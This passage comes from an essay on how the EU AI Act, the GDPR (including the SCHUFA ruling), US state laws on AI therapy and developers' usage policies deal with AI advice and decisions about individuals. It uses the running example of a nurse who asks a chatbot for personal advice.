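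Deployers could use the system's logs to find out how good their overseers are. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a tool like Allegheny's, which predicts what will happen within two years.

Putting a person in charge of a listed system does not exempt it from the high-risk classification. In an example from the Commission's draft, a job-matching tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override its rankings, because the rankings are a main input to the decision. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a standard format, but not if it profiles people.

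The people affected also have some rights. Deployers that use a listed system in making decisions about people must tell them so. Under *Article 86*, if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation can help people correct false data and supply missing facts. For example, an applicant who learns that an old debt counted against her can reply that she repaid it. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. However, people get an explanation only after the decision, and only if they ask.

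It is unclear when the right in Article 86 begins to apply. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rule that gives the list its effect does not apply until December 2027.

### Is the nurse's chatbot high-risk?

No entry on the list mentions advice to a private person about her own life. Article 86 does not help the nurse because it covers decisions made by a deployer, and she makes this one herself. She does not have a deployer's duties, since Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes an exemption for people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The exemption sensibly spares her from keeping logs, but it also means that she, the only person overseeing the advice, has no right to training or support.

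Whether the chatbot itself is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider describes. Under the European Commission's draft, the purpose of a system presented as useful for almost anything includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that advises companies on such tools, argues instead that the user determines what a general tool is for, so a company that uses one to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties.

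Even if the Commission's reading prevails, it may not help the nurse. A chatbot could be classed as high-risk because recruiters can use it to rank CVs, and its provider would then need suitable data on job applicants. That requirement would probably not extend to data on people who leave work to care for a parent.

The draft's examples show that whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on who offers it. A system that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to the nurse is high-risk. If she asks a general chatbot which jobs to apply for in her father's city, she may get similar suggestions from a system that is not high-risk. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service is also high-risk, and some medical chatbots may qualify as regulated medical devices.

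The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of the year (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). Chatbot providers must already make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the amendments did not postpone this duty. Disclosure fills none of the four gaps, although it may remind the nurse that the chatbot has never met her brother.

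### Scores that somebody else relies on

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

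An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice addressed a version of this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not reveal how it had weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have made the decision. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

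The ruling makes it harder to use a token reviewer as a defence, but it is unclear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Allegheny's call workers dismissed about a third of the reports the tool flagged, so they did not follow it automatically. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is closer to the SCHUFA case.

AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion arguing that the GDPR's similar right to an explanation, which already existed, may limit the practical effect of Article 86. Article 86 can still matter when a human really weighs the score, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

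Article 22 helps most with one of the four gaps, when a record lacks a fact that the person can supply. It does not help people whose kind of case is missing from the training data, since they may never find out. It also does not apply to the nurse's chatbot, because the chatbot makes no decisions about her.

### Complete data against no more than necessary

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principle of data minimisation, under which personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. On paper, this conflicts less with the AI Act's demand for complete data than it seems to, because both requirements depend on the data's purpose. The word "adequate" rules out collecting too little data, and *Recital 67*, an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, links completeness to the purpose before turning to data protection.

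Research also suggests that developers can collect less data with little loss of accuracy. Uninformative variables made the schizophrenia models worse, and answers to two questions about intentions predicted about as well as decades of Dutch records.

The difficulty is that somebody has to know in advance which facts matter. Cantrell and colleagues found that one feature was enough to predict household income, but they could find this only because they had collected thousands of others. A developer who gathers only facts that already seem relevant may never learn about the neighbour who looked after Lola.

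A provider needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether a model works equally well for every ethnic group, but the GDPR generally forbids it to process that information. Article 10 of the AI Act originally made an exception for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments deleted that exception and put the rules in a new Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the legal basis for some of this processing. This makes it easier to detect which groups are missing from the data, but it doesn't supply the missing data.

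Verification can also require more data than the advice itself. A bank statement would confirm the nurse's savings but might reveal which clinic she visits and which political party she supports. Her brother's messages would help with the one-sided account, but they are his personal data, and he has not agreed to share them. Her father's diagnosis raises the same problem. Data protection law mostly does not apply to her when she discusses her family privately, but the company that stores the conversation has duties under it. So when the AI cannot verify information, data minimisation can conflict with good advice. The company could reduce the conflict by letting her show the bank statement without storing it.

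### US states and AI therapists

In the United States, the rules closest to personal advice are state laws about who may offer care or claim to be qualified.

| State | Took effect | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Providers may not claim that an AI system can give mental or behavioural health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
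| California | January 2026 | AI products may not use terms that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice |

The Illinois law lets therapists use AI for administrative work but does not let the AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. It does not cover peer support, religious counselling or self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A chatbot that helps the nurse list reasons to resign is therefore probably legal, while one sold as a therapist for exhausted carers is not. Many conversations will fall between these two cases.

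In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these rules may not last.

Advice is a credence good, so people who cannot judge it may judge the adviser instead. These laws address the risk that a false licence will mislead them. The laws of Nevada and California leave all four data gaps unchanged. Illinois goes further by requiring a professional, who can at least question the client, though people who can't afford one may have no adviser at all.

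### What developers say they will do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have rules about advice, but most of them govern what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids people to use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI's head of health research said the model's behaviour had not changed, after some users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. The policy can make a clinic that builds a service on ChatGPT responsible for having a doctor check its advice, but it adds no such check when a patient types symptoms into ChatGPT at home.

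The same policy forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit and insurance, which are on the EU's high-risk list. This rule would probably not keep ChatGPT off that list, because it still permits these uses with review, and under the Commission's draft human involvement does not change a system's classification.

In August 2025 OpenAI also announced a change in how ChatGPT should behave. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons, not give an answer. In the terms of Cheng, Lam and colleagues, this moves the model from decision-maker to strategist. It is the rule most directly aimed at missing facts about the user, because the questions can bring them out. It also suits choices that depend on what the person values. But ChatGPT still has only the user's side,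 and a list of pros and cons based on one person's account can be as lopsided as a verdict. Applied too strictly, the rule would also keep ChatGPT from giving a plain answer to someone whose partner is violent.

When a business uses Claude to advise consumers in fields such as law, health care and finance, Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the advice and the business to disclose that it uses AI. People who talk to Claude directly get no such review. For these conversations, the document Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe Claude's intended character takes a different approach from OpenAI's statement. It compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge, who speaks frankly about your situation instead of giving overcautious advice.

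That would avoid useless referrals for people who have no professional to consult. But a friend with a doctor's knowledge often knows your situation already, while Claude usually has to ask. This ideal requires more facts about the user than OpenAI's does, because a frank recommendation based on the wrong facts can do more harm than a list of considerations.

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health, finance and law. It also bars automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas unless a human supervises them. The first rule resembles California's and the second resembles Article 22, but neither concerns what the model knows about the person asking.

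None of these rules requires a developer to find out how its users' decisions turned out. A developer could ask a sample of willing users a year later, but it would have to store their original questions and the AI's answers, and people who regretted their decisions might be the least likely to reply.
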